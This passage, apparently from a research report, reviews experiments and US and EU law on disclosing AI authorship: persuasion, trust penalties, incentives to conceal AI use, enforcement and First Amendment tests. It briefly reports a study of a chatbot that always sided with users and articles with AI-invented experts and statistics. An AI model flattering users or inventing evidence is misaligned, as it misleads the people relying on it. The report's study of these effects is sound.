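A stronger label might reduce persuasion more than a plain one. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, using a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the article and the researchers edited it. The article influenced readers about as much under ChatGPT's name as under the name of a fictional human author.

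Before reading the article, some participants saw a passage explaining that AI can repeat human biases and invent information. The passage made them trust AI-generated information less in general, but it did not significantly reduce the article's influence. ChatGPT's standard note that it can make mistakes had no effect on trust or on the article's influence.

In a second experiment, the article included invented experts and statistics. A longer warning again reduced general trust in AI without significantly reducing the article's influence (p = 0.071). A short correction after the article, saying that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading, reduced the article's influence. People who saw both the warning and the correction did not differ significantly from people who had never read the misleading arguments. The correction alone was not significantly better than the warning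 alone, so the warning may have helped a little.

Participants may have lacked the knowledge to act on their suspicion. Someone who distrusts AI but knows little about tax policy can't tell which claims to reject. Likewise, a customer who hears that AI wrote the worker's answers still doesn't know which one is wrong. If the worker wrongly told her that the insurance policy covers floods, she needs to hear that it doesn't.

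Warnings about flattery have a similar weakness. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A notice that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Warning people that it might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less and see it as less objective. But the warning did not reliably make them less sure they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

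### Effects on unlabelled messages

Labels can also change how people treat unlabelled messages. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research on an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make the others seem more credible. The effect persisted even when researchers explained the labelling policy to participants.

AI labels on images seem to have a similar effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims paired with AI-made images. But they also made people more willing to believe false claims paired with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims paired with labelled AI images. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out that another, earlier experiment included only misleading AI-made images, so it could not measure any harm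 labels did to honest posts.

Suppose two advocacy groups send AI-written letters to a legislator, and only one discloses it. If the effect carries over from images to letters, the legislator may discount the labelled letters even if everything in them is true. He may also assume that constituents wrote the unlabelled ones. A group could gain more by ignoring a disclosure rule as more groups comply with it.

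### When a person delivers the words

The closest field evidence to AI-scripted speech comes from a German savings bank. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked customers to decide whether to invest in each of ten personal loans, first without advice and then with it. Two of the groups received identical advice that bankers had produced with the help of an AI model. The researchers told the 42 customers in one group about the AI, and told the 43 in the other only that the advice came from a banker.

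Customers who knew that their banker had used AI followed her advice 5.4 percentage points less often than customers who did not know, but the difference was not statistically significant. The standard error was 3.7 points, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 13 points to a small rise. Customers who knew that a banker and AI had produced their advice together followed it 15.5 points more often than a third group, who received advice from the AI model alone. Having a banker involved seems to have mattered more to customers than learning that she had used AI.

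This result may not apply directly to case A, because the study differed from it in several ways. The AI model supplied risk ratings, but the bankers made their own recommendations, which differed from the model's in 30% of cases, whereas the worker in case A reads out what is on his screen. Customers who were told about the AI also saw how accurate it was, which may have reassured them, while the other customers saw no accuracy figure for the banker. All the customers read the advice on a screen, with research assistants guiding them through the study, so no banker had to persuade them in conversation.

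The table compares the conditions of the main experiments with those of case A.

| Setting | Who or what delivers the words? | Would people know about the AI without disclosure? | Can people easily leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Text with no named sender | Only 31% thought AI wrote it | No |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | A chatbot | Yes, almost everyone | Not during the first two exchanges |
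| Luo and colleagues | A chatbot on the phone | Probably not | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Text on a screen, from a banker | No | No |
| Case A | A worker on the phone | Probably not | Yes |

Corti and Gillespie came closer to the format of case A when they told some participants that the person in front of them might be repeating a chatbot's words. But they measured whether participants believed this, and did not try to persuade them or sell them anything.

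A call centre could run the missing experiment fairly easily. Its workers would all read from the same agent-assist tool, and the firm would randomly assign customers to hear about it at the start of the call, just before paying or not at all. Until someone does this, the most reasonable guess is that an announcement at the start would reduce sales, though by far less than in the 2019 experiment, because the customer would still be talking to a person. The wording would probably matter too. *Unspectacular Feed* cites work by Altay and Gilardi that linked scepticism about AI-labelled headlines to an assumption that AI had done everything. "AI helps me look up answers" may therefore lose fewer customers than "AI writes what I say", though in case A only the second statement is a full description.

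The experiments are least informative about case C, because they mostly measure whether an argument or a piece of advice works, and a legislator also reads a letter as a sign that a voter cares. If he learns that AI wrote the letter, he might give that voter's view less weight even if his own opinion of the bill doesn't change.

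## Does disclosure reduce trust in the speaker?

Telling people that AI wrote a message often makes them trust the sender less, even when the message stays about as persuasive. This is the disclosure penalty. It seems largest for personal messages such as condolences and apologies, while some experiments on impersonal exchanges found almost no penalty. Senders who don't disclose mostly avoid it, because readers seldom suspect AI unless someone mentions it.

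Almost all the evidence concerns written messages or other desk work, so it applies more directly to the email in case B and the letter in case C than to the phone call in case A.

### Schilke and Reimann's experiments

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Disclosing AI use reduced trust in every one, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Job applicants who admitted using AI to write a cover letter were also trusted less.

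The cover letter is the closest of these to case B. The professor delegated a judgement about students' work, which is a bigger step than delegating the wording of an email, so the 16% figure may not apply to an AI-drafted message.

Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. Several of the laws covered earlier lift the duty to disclose once a suitable person has checked the text. These results suggest that a firm exempt for this reason would lose trust if it disclosed its use of AI, even if it also mentioned the check.

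Ober reports that trust dropped further when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running a detector, than when people disclosed it themselves.

### Why honesty costs trust

Schilke and Reimann explain the penalty through legitimacy, the sense that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. Their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust*, divides legitimacy into three questions an observer might ask: whether people normally do the job this way (typicality), whether the speaker is putting in the effort (commitment), and whether the judgement is really her own (authenticity).

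In one study, researchers asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who says she uses ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Of the 130, 76 had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate, including that she was "taking the easy route". The other 54 had no concerns, so trust can fall on average even when many people don't mind.

In the second study, 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a dismissal notice from the managing director to a colleague. Some saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a gap of 0.46 standard deviations (p = 0.03). This scenario is close to case B, since a human manager sends an AI draft under his own name.

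The ratings were consistent with a sequence in which disclosure first made the director's methods seem unusual, which then made him seem less committed and less authentic. But the researchers measured these impressions without varying them separately, so the order is uncertain. If the sequence is right, the penalty should shrink as AI drafting becomes ordinary, though the two researchers left open whether it will in an essay for the University of Arizona. Participants who used AI frequently also penalized the director, which suggests that familiarity alone will not remove the penalty.

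### Personal messages

The kind of message matters too. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) gave 261 people in Japan four texts each, drawn from 18 that included an encyclopedia entry, a campaign speech and a letter to a friend in hospital. Participants rated the author, were told that AI had "generated or edited" a certain percentage of the text, and rated the author again. AI had written all the texts, and the researchers randomly chose which sentences to highlight as AI's work. Many participants still described the writing as mechanical or unnatural after seeing the label.

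Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability fell further as the disclosed percentage rose. On scales from −18 to 18, trustworthiness fell about 2 points more for social messages, such as a thank-you letter, than for factual descriptions, and caring fell about 3 points more. Competence fell less for social messages. Readers of an AI-written thank-you letter apparently doubted the author's sincerity more than her ability.

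One participant questioned whether an apology was sincere even though they believed AI had contributed only 10% of the letter. Another would have preferred a few words of encouragement in the author's own voice to a long letter written with AI.

The study is less informative about political speeches because it grouped the campaign speech with the apology letter and a comment on a news article as persuasive writing. Trust fell about as much for that group as for factual texts, but a larger drop for the apology could have masked a smaller one for the speech.

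The order of events may also have inflated the penalty. Participants formed an impression of a human author and then learned about the AI, which is more like discovering AI use later than reading a label at the top of a message. Readers who knew more about AI reacted less negatively, and some thought better of the author. This is in some tension with Schilke and Reimann's finding about frequent users, though such readers may lose less trust and still lose some.

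Disclosing AI use can provoke a strong reaction, as it did at Vanderbilt University in February 2023. After a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, an office at Vanderbilt's Peabody College emailed its community about the shooting. Two deans and a graduate student signed the email. Small print identified the text as a paraphrase from ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023).

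A student whose sister attended Michigan State told the campus newspaper that there was a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about community, HuffPost reported. One dean apologised the next day for "poor judgment". Castillo (2023) reported in *Vanderbilt Apologizes For ChatGPT-Generated Email About Michigan State Shooting* that two deans were stepping back from their duties.

In its apology, the college stood by the email's message of inclusivity and regretted only the use of ChatGPT to write it. In Goffman's terms, the college was still willing to be the principal, but its readers wanted a human author. The deans had disclosed the use of AI themselves, and without the small print their readers might never have known. This single case became news because it went badly, so it cannot show how often such messages backfire. Other institutions may have sent AI-written condolences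 without disclosing it and received no complaints.

### The trust game

Purcell and colleagues found much less cause for worry in two experiments with 1,637 people in the United States, who played a trust game for real money.

Player A starts with 10 points and chooses how many to send to player B, a stranger. The points triple on the way, and B decides how many to send back. If A sends 6, B receives 18. A then finishes with 13 points if B returns 9, but only 4 if B returns nothing. Each point is worth 10 cents, so A takes a financial risk by trusting B. Before A chooses, B writes A a short message to win that trust. Half the Bs wrote alone, and half had a predictive-text tool that suggested words as they typed.

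In the first experiment, 602 participants in role A read one message each. Some learned that B could use an AI tool, some learned that B could not, and the rest learned only that B might have used one. The three groups did not differ significantly in the points they sent (p = 0.068) or in how much they said they trusted B. The result for points was close to the usual threshold, so a small effect remained possible.

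In the second study, 493 participants in role A each read eight messages, half of them written with AI help. They sent slightly fewer points in response to the AI-assisted messages (p = 0.023), but AI use accounted for only about 1% of the variation in points sent and had no significant effect on stated trust. Disclosure made no significant difference either, and the small drop in points did not depend on it.

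This suggests the loss came from something in the messages. AI-assisted messages were longer and warmer, but software that analyses word choice scored them as less authentic. They also contained fewer words about numbers. Perhaps their writers made fewer concrete promises, such as "I will send back half of whatever you give me", though the researchers did not test this.

AI saved the Bs time. In the second experiment, Bs who had the tool earned more trust per minute of writing, whether or not A knew about it. A salesperson who sends dozens of routine emails a day might accept a tiny loss of trust to save that time.

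Purcell and colleagues limit their conclusion to one-off, transactional dealings. The players had not dealt with each other before and would not do so again, and nobody was grieving or apologising. The researchers leave open whether the result would hold between a doctor and patient or a politician and constituent.

### Why the results differ

The As did not report lower trust in AI users either, so a gap between what people say and what they do when their own money is at stake explains little here. In other settings, people will pay to punish someone for using AI. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) let 491 people in the UK spend up to 40p of their own money to destroy bonuses of £1. Other participants had earned these bonuses by counting emojis in a grid, some with answers from an AI model. People destroyed 36% of the bonuses of those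 who had used AI on every task, and the share destroyed rose with the amount of AI use.

Not all of that 36% was a punishment for using AI, since players in such games sometimes destroy money for no obvious reason. Resenting someone for earning an easy £1 is also different from doubting a letter's sincerity. But the experiment shows that people can act on their disapproval of AI users as well as report it on a questionnaire.

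Emotional content explains more of the difference. The trust game was emotionally neutral, while Nakano and colleagues found the largest losses of trust in social messages. They found this within a single study, so differences in method are a less likely cause. Emotional content cannot be the whole explanation, because investors also lost trust in firms over advertisements.

The amount of AI use probably matters too. Purcell and colleagues told As that B could use a writing aid, which is a much milder disclosure than "ChatGPT drafted this". *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) describes an earlier study by Glikson and Asscher in which readers found an AI-assisted apology less sincere and were less willing to forgive. These effects were smaller when AI was used only for translation or grammar. In the trust game, messages with a larger share of AI text also earned slightly fewer points,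 but this pattern is uncertain because few Bs used a moderate amount of AI. Light use seems to reduce the loss of trust but not always prevent it, since Schilke and Reimann found one even for proofreading.

The choice of comparison does not seem to explain the conflicting results. Comparing an AI label with a human label could exaggerate the loss of trust if the human label raised trust. But Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use in a dismissal notice reduced trust compared with saying nothing, while Purcell and colleagues found no significant difference between disclosed AI use and either silence or disclosed human writing.

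People may also mind AI when they think the sender owes them personal effort, though none of these experiments tested this directly. A student expects her professor to read her essay, and a grieving community expects a dean to think about what to say. A stranger in a trust game doesn't owe the other player that effort. Player A mainly wants to know whether B will return the money, and B's use of predictive text is weak evidence about that.

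Several government school teachers whom Farooq and colleagues interviewed reasoned similarly. They did not use AI to mark quizzes, even though an answer key made the results easy to check, because they thought students would look for signs of the teacher's own effort.

If this is right, the worker in case A should lose fairly little trust, because customers already expect call-centre staff to follow a script. The salesperson in case B would risk more by disclosing that AI wrote an apology for a late delivery than by disclosing that it wrote a list of prices. In case C, the constituent's effort is part of the message, since a legislator may treat a letter that took an hour to write as a sign of stronger feeling than one that took a click.

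### News organisations

News readers mostly want an accurate report from an outlet that will answer for its mistakes, so they may care less about a journalist's personal effort. Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, reviewed 47 studies of audiences' trust in AI-produced news and found no consistent loss of trust. Most comparisons showed no difference between articles attributed to AI and those attributed to people.

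Only 10 of the 47 studies tested disclosure, and most of those found no effect or an effect that depended on the circumstances. Readers were more likely to be sceptical when a label implied full automation and gave no sign of human oversight or accountability. This supports the idea behind the EU's human-review exemption, that readers care whether someone is responsible. It also suggests that outlets would benefit from telling readers about the review.

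The review is limited because one author did all the screening and coding, and because the studies measured different things. A reader can believe an article and still think less of the newspaper that used AI to write it, so a study that measures only trust in the article could miss a loss of trust in the newspaper.

Later, smaller studies also have mixed results. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026), an experiment with 40 news readers, compared no disclosure with a one-line notice and a detailed one, and reports that not every disclosure lowered trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) cites other research that found penalties for disclosure in news, and work on advertising that found both positive and negative effects. It notes that all the disclosure research it cites used samples from the United States, the Netherlands or the UK, so results could differ in places with other customs.

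### Suspicion without disclosure

Senders who don't disclose their use of AI can still lose trust if readers already suspect it. In research on online profiles, Jakesch and colleagues found what they called the "Replicant Effect". *Is This Book AI-Generated* (Dibia, 2026) describes it as a loss of trust in AI-written text when people believe that AI wrote some of the items and humans wrote others.

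If a legislator's staff know that AI wrote some of the 500 letters they received about a bill, they may start to doubt any letter that is polished or generic. A constituent who spent an evening writing her own could lose credibility because of what other people sent.

Readers have so far rarely voiced such suspicion about books. Dibia found that reviewers raised the possibility of AI authorship in 4.4% of 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers. The figure was 35.1% for books about generative AI (only 13 of 37 reviews) and below 6% in every other category, including gardening, where reviewers pointed to evidence such as authors who did not seem to exist.

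Some reviewers seemed to use "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Reviews that mentioned AI also contained more complaints about thin content, but it is unclear whether suspicion made readers harsher or bad writing made them suspicious. The study could not establish which books AI had written, and it focused on the most visible criticism, so it cannot show how common suspicion is among readers in general.

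Mistaken suspicion can affect judgements too. In *LLM or Human*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed research abstracts to 69 people with relevant technical knowledge. The participants could not reliably tell which abstracts AI had written, but their beliefs about AI involvement influenced how clear and credible they found the text. They rated human abstracts edited by AI highest and abstracts written entirely by AI lowest. The AI text came from a fairly small, older model, so current models might do better.

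Denying AI use may not help an honest writer much. Niszczota and Grützner found that people destroyed more of someone's bonus when that person reported not using AI than when they could see that the person had not used it, apparently because they suspected that some of the denials were false. In a study by Nakano and colleagues, participants reacted more favourably when told that a text contained no AI writing, and some then rated the author more highly. That assurance came from the researchers, who had no reputation to protect. A constituent who adds "I wrote this myself" to her letter has no neutral party to vouch for her.

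### The incentive to stay silent

Most senders face little suspicion. Zhu and Molnar asked 647 people in the United States to judge the sender of an email in one of four imagined situations. Some participants were told that AI wrote the email, some that the sender wrote it, and some that it could be either. The rest were told nothing about AI.

If readers weighed the possibilities, their impression of a sender who might have used AI would be an average:

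impression = (chance of human writing × impression of a human writer) + (chance of AI writing × impression of an AI user)

In the experiment, people who heard nothing about AI judged the sender almost exactly as if the sender had written the message alone, even though 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages themselves in the previous two weeks. Even people who learned that AI was a possibility formed overly positive impressions. For example, if readers rate a known human writer at 6 and a known AI user at 4, and think the two are equally likely, they should rate an uncertain sender at 5. A higher rating would be too positive.

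A sender who uses AI therefore gets the benefit of having written the message, provided that she says nothing and nobody finds out. Exposure is the main risk. Whether silence pays depends on how likely exposure is and how much more it costs than honesty:

silence pays if q < (H − D) / (H − E)

Here q is the chance of exposure, H is the trust she has if nobody finds out, D is the trust she keeps if she discloses, and E is the trust she keeps if somebody else exposes her. Suppose H is 100 and D is 80, in line with the 20% loss for graphic designers. If E is 60, which is a guess, she keeps more trust on average by staying silent as long as q is below 50%.

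For the worker in case A, the chance that a customer will find out during a call is close to zero, so he has little reason to volunteer the information. The salesperson in case B writes to the same client repeatedly, so the risk accumulates. If each email carried an independent 2% chance of exposure, the chance that the client would find out would pass 50% after 35 emails.

Organisations with a long-term reputation have the most to lose if people discover their undisclosed use of AI. Long (2025), in *The disclosure dilemma*, tested AI-written public health messages on 1,500 people. Disclosing the AI at the start made the messages less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. When people learned about the AI only afterwards, they trusted the source substantially less. A health agency that expects journalists to look into its methods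 might therefore choose to disclose, even though people would retain less of its advice about vaccines.

A legal duty to disclose would still leave an incentive to hide AI use, because people who complied would lose trust that those who ignored the duty would usually keep. Schilke and Reimann warn of this and argue that any mandate needs strong enforcement. Without it, two salespeople at the same firm could send their clients the same AI-written apology, and the one who disclosed the AI's role would seem less sincere.

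## Could a disclosure duty be enforced and survive in court?

Regulators could probably enforce a duty to disclose AI authorship against a large call centre, whose software can record what it tells workers to say. Enforcing one against a small firm or a private person would be much harder. In the United States, a narrow duty on sales calls has a reasonable chance of surviving a free-speech challenge, but a duty on people who write to legislators would probably fail.

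### Proving who wrote the words

Detectors and watermarks work poorly on short spoken replies, so an investigator in case A would need other evidence. The best source is the agent-assist tool's log, if it keeps one, which shows each line the tool displayed and when. A call recording shows what the worker said next. Neither is enough alone, because he may have ignored the screen and the recording doesn't show where his words came from, but comparing them can establish how much of his speech AI wrote. If he speaks 600 words on a call and 450 of them match lines that appeared on his screen seconds earlier, AI wrote three-quarters of what the customer heard him say.

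Other documents can show whether this was the firm's policy. The contract with the software vendor shows what the firm bought. A training manual may require workers to read each line exactly, and a bonus scheme may reward them for it. The workers will know about all of this, and one who has a grievance may be the regulator's first source.

Investigators could also pose as customers and make test calls. These would show whether workers make the disclosure, but not whether they have to, since workers who give identical answers may be reading a script that a person wrote. It would help to ask about something unusual, such as insuring a houseboat that doubles as a pottery studio. If four workers give nearly the same answer, a person is unlikely to have scripted it in advance.

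A firm could hinder an investigation by not keeping logs. The federal Telemarketing Sales Rule already requires sellers and telemarketers to keep a copy of each substantially different script for five years, but it is unclear how this applies to a tool that writes new lines on every call. A disclosure law would therefore need to require logs expressly. Logs that include the customer's questions would reduce her privacy, because they would preserve much of what she said.

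| | Large call centre (case A) | Small firm (case B) | Private person (case C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Tool logs, call recordings, contracts, training manuals | Chat history in the salesperson's account | Chat history on a personal device; the advocacy group's files |
| Likely first clue | A staff complaint or test call | A complaint from a colleague or client | A complaint from the legislator's office |
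| Main obstacle | Missing logs | Accounts the firm does not control | Cost and intrusion |

In case B, the firm's managers may be able to retrieve the salesperson's chats if the firm pays for her account. If she pays for it herself, they may not know it exists, and she can delete the history. A client who receives a polite, accurate email also has little reason to complain.

Officials might have to examine a constituent's phone to find out whether AI wrote her letter. Searching a private person's phone could do more harm than the missing label. In case C, officials would do better to start with the advocacy group, which has the template, the instructions it gave the AI system and a list of the people it contacted.

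### Who would be liable?

The employer is the obvious party to hold liable in case A, because it chooses the tool, controls the records and sets the sales targets. If only the worker were liable, the firm could adopt a disclosure policy but pay commission in a way that encouraged him to ignore it. US employers are generally responsible for what their employees do in the course of their work, and the EU AI Act treats the firm as the deployer.

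Outsourcing complicates enforcement. In one example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that commissions an advertising agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. By analogy, an insurer that hired a call centre to sell its policies and asked no questions about the call centre's software could avoid a duty on deployers, while one that specified the tool might not. The Telemarketing Sales Rule covers both sellers and telemarketers, so a US duty built on it could reach both companies.

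The tool's vendor is a less likely defendant, but the same rule prohibits anyone from substantially helping a telemarketer while knowing, or deliberately avoiding knowing, that the telemarketer is breaking certain provisions. If disclosure became one of those provisions, a vendor that advertised its scripts as "impossible to spot" would be at risk, but one whose tool displayed the disclosure at the start of each call until the firm switched it off would have a good defence.

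### The US enforcement record

California's bot law, the longest-running US test of a duty to disclose automation, took effect in 2019 and appears to have led to no publicly reported enforcement action. Compliance may be part of the reason, since many companies label their chatbots anyway. But the law was also poorly equipped for enforcement from the start.

The lawyers' association ABTL (2019) concluded from the legislative history that customers probably cannot sue under the law themselves. That history also contains an estimate that enforcement would cost the state's justice department tens of thousands of dollars, which would not pay for one full-time lawyer for a year. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under California's Unfair Competition Law, but it is often hard to establish whether someone online is in California. DLA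 Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) adds that the intent the law requires may often be hard to prove.

AB 410, a failed bill to broaden the law, would have removed some of these obstacles. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have dropped the intent test for its new duty and expressly let district attorneys, county counsel and city lawyers bring cases.

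Maine's law is easier for plaintiffs to use because, as DLA Piper notes, they need not prove that the bot actually misled or injured anyone. Maine's law dates from 2025 and Utah's first AI disclosure law from 2024, so neither has a long enforcement record.

State attorneys general have meanwhile turned to older laws, using consumer-protection, licensing, privacy and advertising rules against AI products, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults. California's attorney general has also announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, *California Continues to Lead on AI with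 New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, 2025).

These laws could apply to an undisclosed bot even where no specific disclosure statute does, as the law firm Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) points out. They are less useful when a person delivers an AI-written script without saying so, because a regulator would still have to show that knowing AI wrote it was likely to affect the customer's decision.

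### Supervision and fines in the EU

In the EU, national market-surveillance authorities enforce Article 50 for most AI systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces it for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A chatbot from a company that trains its own model would therefore generally fall to the AI Office, while an agent-assist tool built on another company's model would fall to a national authority.

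Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, and authorities can also act without a complaint. The EU's general product-surveillance law lets them demand documents, inspect premises without notice and obtain samples under a false identity. These powers are close to what an investigator would need in case A, if Article 50 applied to it.

Deployers as well as providers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The limit is the higher figure for most companies, but the lower one for those that are small or medium-sized. A firm with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined up to €60,000, and one with a turnover of €1 billion up to €30 million. The maximum for EU institutions is €750,000. Authorities must also consider factors such as negligence, the consequences of the violation and how far the offender cooperated.

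The European Commission says supervisors will focus on whether companies that sign the code of practice on marking and labelling follow it. It says companies that don't sign may get more requests for information and have to explain how their own methods compare. Supervisors may also treat compliance with the code as a reason to reduce a fine.

Article 50 has applied only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how authorities will use these powers. The duty to label AI-written text on matters of public interest depends on when the text is published, so an organisation that generated an article in July and published it in September had to label it unless an exemption applied.

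### Commercial speech: *Zauderer* and *NIFLA*

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power both to silence people and to make them speak. How closely courts examine a compelled disclosure depends largely on whether the speech is commercial.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The state disciplined him, and the Supreme Court upheld the discipline for this omission because an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding facts about his own services. Under this test, a state can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about the terms of its services if the duty is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified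 or unduly burdensome.

The Court showed the limits of that test in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to tell women about state-funded services that included abortion. The Court held 5–4 that the *Zauderer* test did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion was a controversial subject.

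A second notice required unlicensed clinics to disclose that they had no licence. The notice stated a plain fact about the clinics themselves, but it probably failed even the *Zauderer* test. The state had shown only a hypothetical harm, and a clinic's advertisement might have to carry the notice in as many as 13 languages.

Lower courts have continued to uphold laws that require businesses to disclose facts. In *Small Business Finance Association v. Mohseni* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied the *Zauderer* test to disclosures that California requires from companies that offer financing to small businesses. In another case, a district court refused to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

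The closest parallel to case A is a New York law that requires sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued, and a federal judge ruled against it in October 2025. In the decision, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), he reasoned that the notice was "necessarily accurate" because the duty applied only when a seller had used such pricing.

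The retailers appealed, and the National Retail Federation's *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026) argues that the judge should not have used the *Zauderer* test. WLF, a free-market legal group, supported the appeal and objected in *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026) to an "ominous" disclaimer where the state had shown no public harm. The New York Attorney General defended the law in the *Brief for Appellee* (2026), with support from the privacy organisation EPIC (2026).

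The wording of a disclosure can determine which legal test a court applies. According to FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit's January 9, 2026 Hearing on SB 261*, a district court treated companies' emissions figures as factual disclosures but applied a stricter test to reports on climate-related financial risk, which require judgement. The Ninth Circuit later let California require figures for companies' own emissions and purchased energy but temporarily blocked the risk reports and figures for indirect emissions, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

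The statement "AI is writing the answers I read to you" is like an emissions figure in that it can be checked, in this case against a log. "AI may have substantially influenced this conversation" requires more judgement, so the firm would have a better argument against being required to say it.

### Would a duty in case A survive?

The state's best argument is that the disclosure is a short, true statement about how the firm provides its own service. Like New York's pricing notice, it would be accurate because it would be required only when it was true, in this case when a worker was reading AI-written lines. Callers already have to identify the seller and the purpose of the call, and one more sentence adds little to that.

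The firm's best argument is that the sentence corrects no deception. Customers know that call-centre workers use scripts, and a policy costs the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the description. Requiring disclosure only for AI-written scripts might also imply that they are less reliable than human-written ones. After *NIFLA*, the state would need evidence of a real harm. The evidence so far is thin, since no experiment has shown that customers on live calls buy worse products when they don't know who wrote the script.

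Evidence that disclosure changes behaviour would help both the state and the firm. If the announcement made many customers hang up, the state could argue that authorship clearly matters to them, and the firm could argue that the law was destroying lawful sales calls. Both could cite Luo and colleagues' experiment, although it concerned machine callers.

A narrow duty would probably survive in court if it required a short, accurate statement, set a clear threshold for how much AI involvement triggers it, and was backed by evidence that some customers are misled. A long warning about the dangers of AI, or a duty on every worker who glances at an AI summary, would be much easier to challenge.

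California's AB 3030, which requires clinics to label some AI-written messages to patients, has an additional defence. In *NIFLA* the Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection, but it accepted rules on professional conduct that affect speech incidentally, such as those requiring informed consent to treatment. California could argue that before a patient relies on her results, she needs to know that no professional has checked them.

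### Political speech: *Riley* and *McIntyre*

Courts are far more suspicious of compelled disclosures outside commerce. They usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest that no less restrictive measure would serve.

*Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988) is especially relevant because it concerned paid speakers. North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors, before asking for money, what share of their recent collections had actually gone to charity. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement, holding that forcing people to state facts burdens speech just as forcing them to state opinions does, and that any commercial part of a charitable appeal was inseparable from the advocacy. The justices also reasoned that a donor who disliked the figure would hang up the telephone before the fundraiser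 could explain it. The state could instead publish the figures itself and prosecute fraud.

Courts would probably apply the *Zauderer* test to a disclosure duty when the worker in case A sells insurance, but *Riley*'s much stricter test when he reads from the same agent-assist tool to raise money for a cancer charity. In a footnote, the *Riley* majority accepted that a state could require a fundraiser to disclose that he is a paid professional. That reasoning might also allow a state to require a brief statement about AI, but such a statement would describe how he produced his message, not whether he is paid to deliver it.

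Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets opposing a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio fined her $100 for leaving out her name and address. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the law as it applied to her leaflets, because an author's freedom to decide what her message contains includes the choice to remain anonymous. The Court also reasoned that a stranger's name would do little to help readers judge her argument, and that Ohio had other laws against fraud.

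### The election deepfake rulings

The most relevant recent case is *Kohls v. Bonta*. Christopher Kohls used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice in a parody of one of her campaign adverts. California then passed AB 2839, which prohibited certain deceptive audio and visual election content and allowed parody only with a disclaimer. In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California permanently barred the state from enforcing the law against Kohls and two other plaintiffs (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

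Judge John Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But he noted that the law punished content that might harm a candidate but not content that might help one, and that it let almost any recipient sue. He also found that the state had not shown why defamation law, fact-checking and replies from other speakers would not be enough.

Mendez considered the disclaimer separately. California compared it to the disclosures that campaign donors and advertisers must make, which courts examine less strictly. He rejected the comparison and applied strict scrutiny. Because of the required text size, the disclaimer could fill the whole screen, and he concluded that it would "kill the joke". The disclaimer would have failed even without the size requirement, because the law would still have singled out parody while leaving other deceptive content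 unlabelled.

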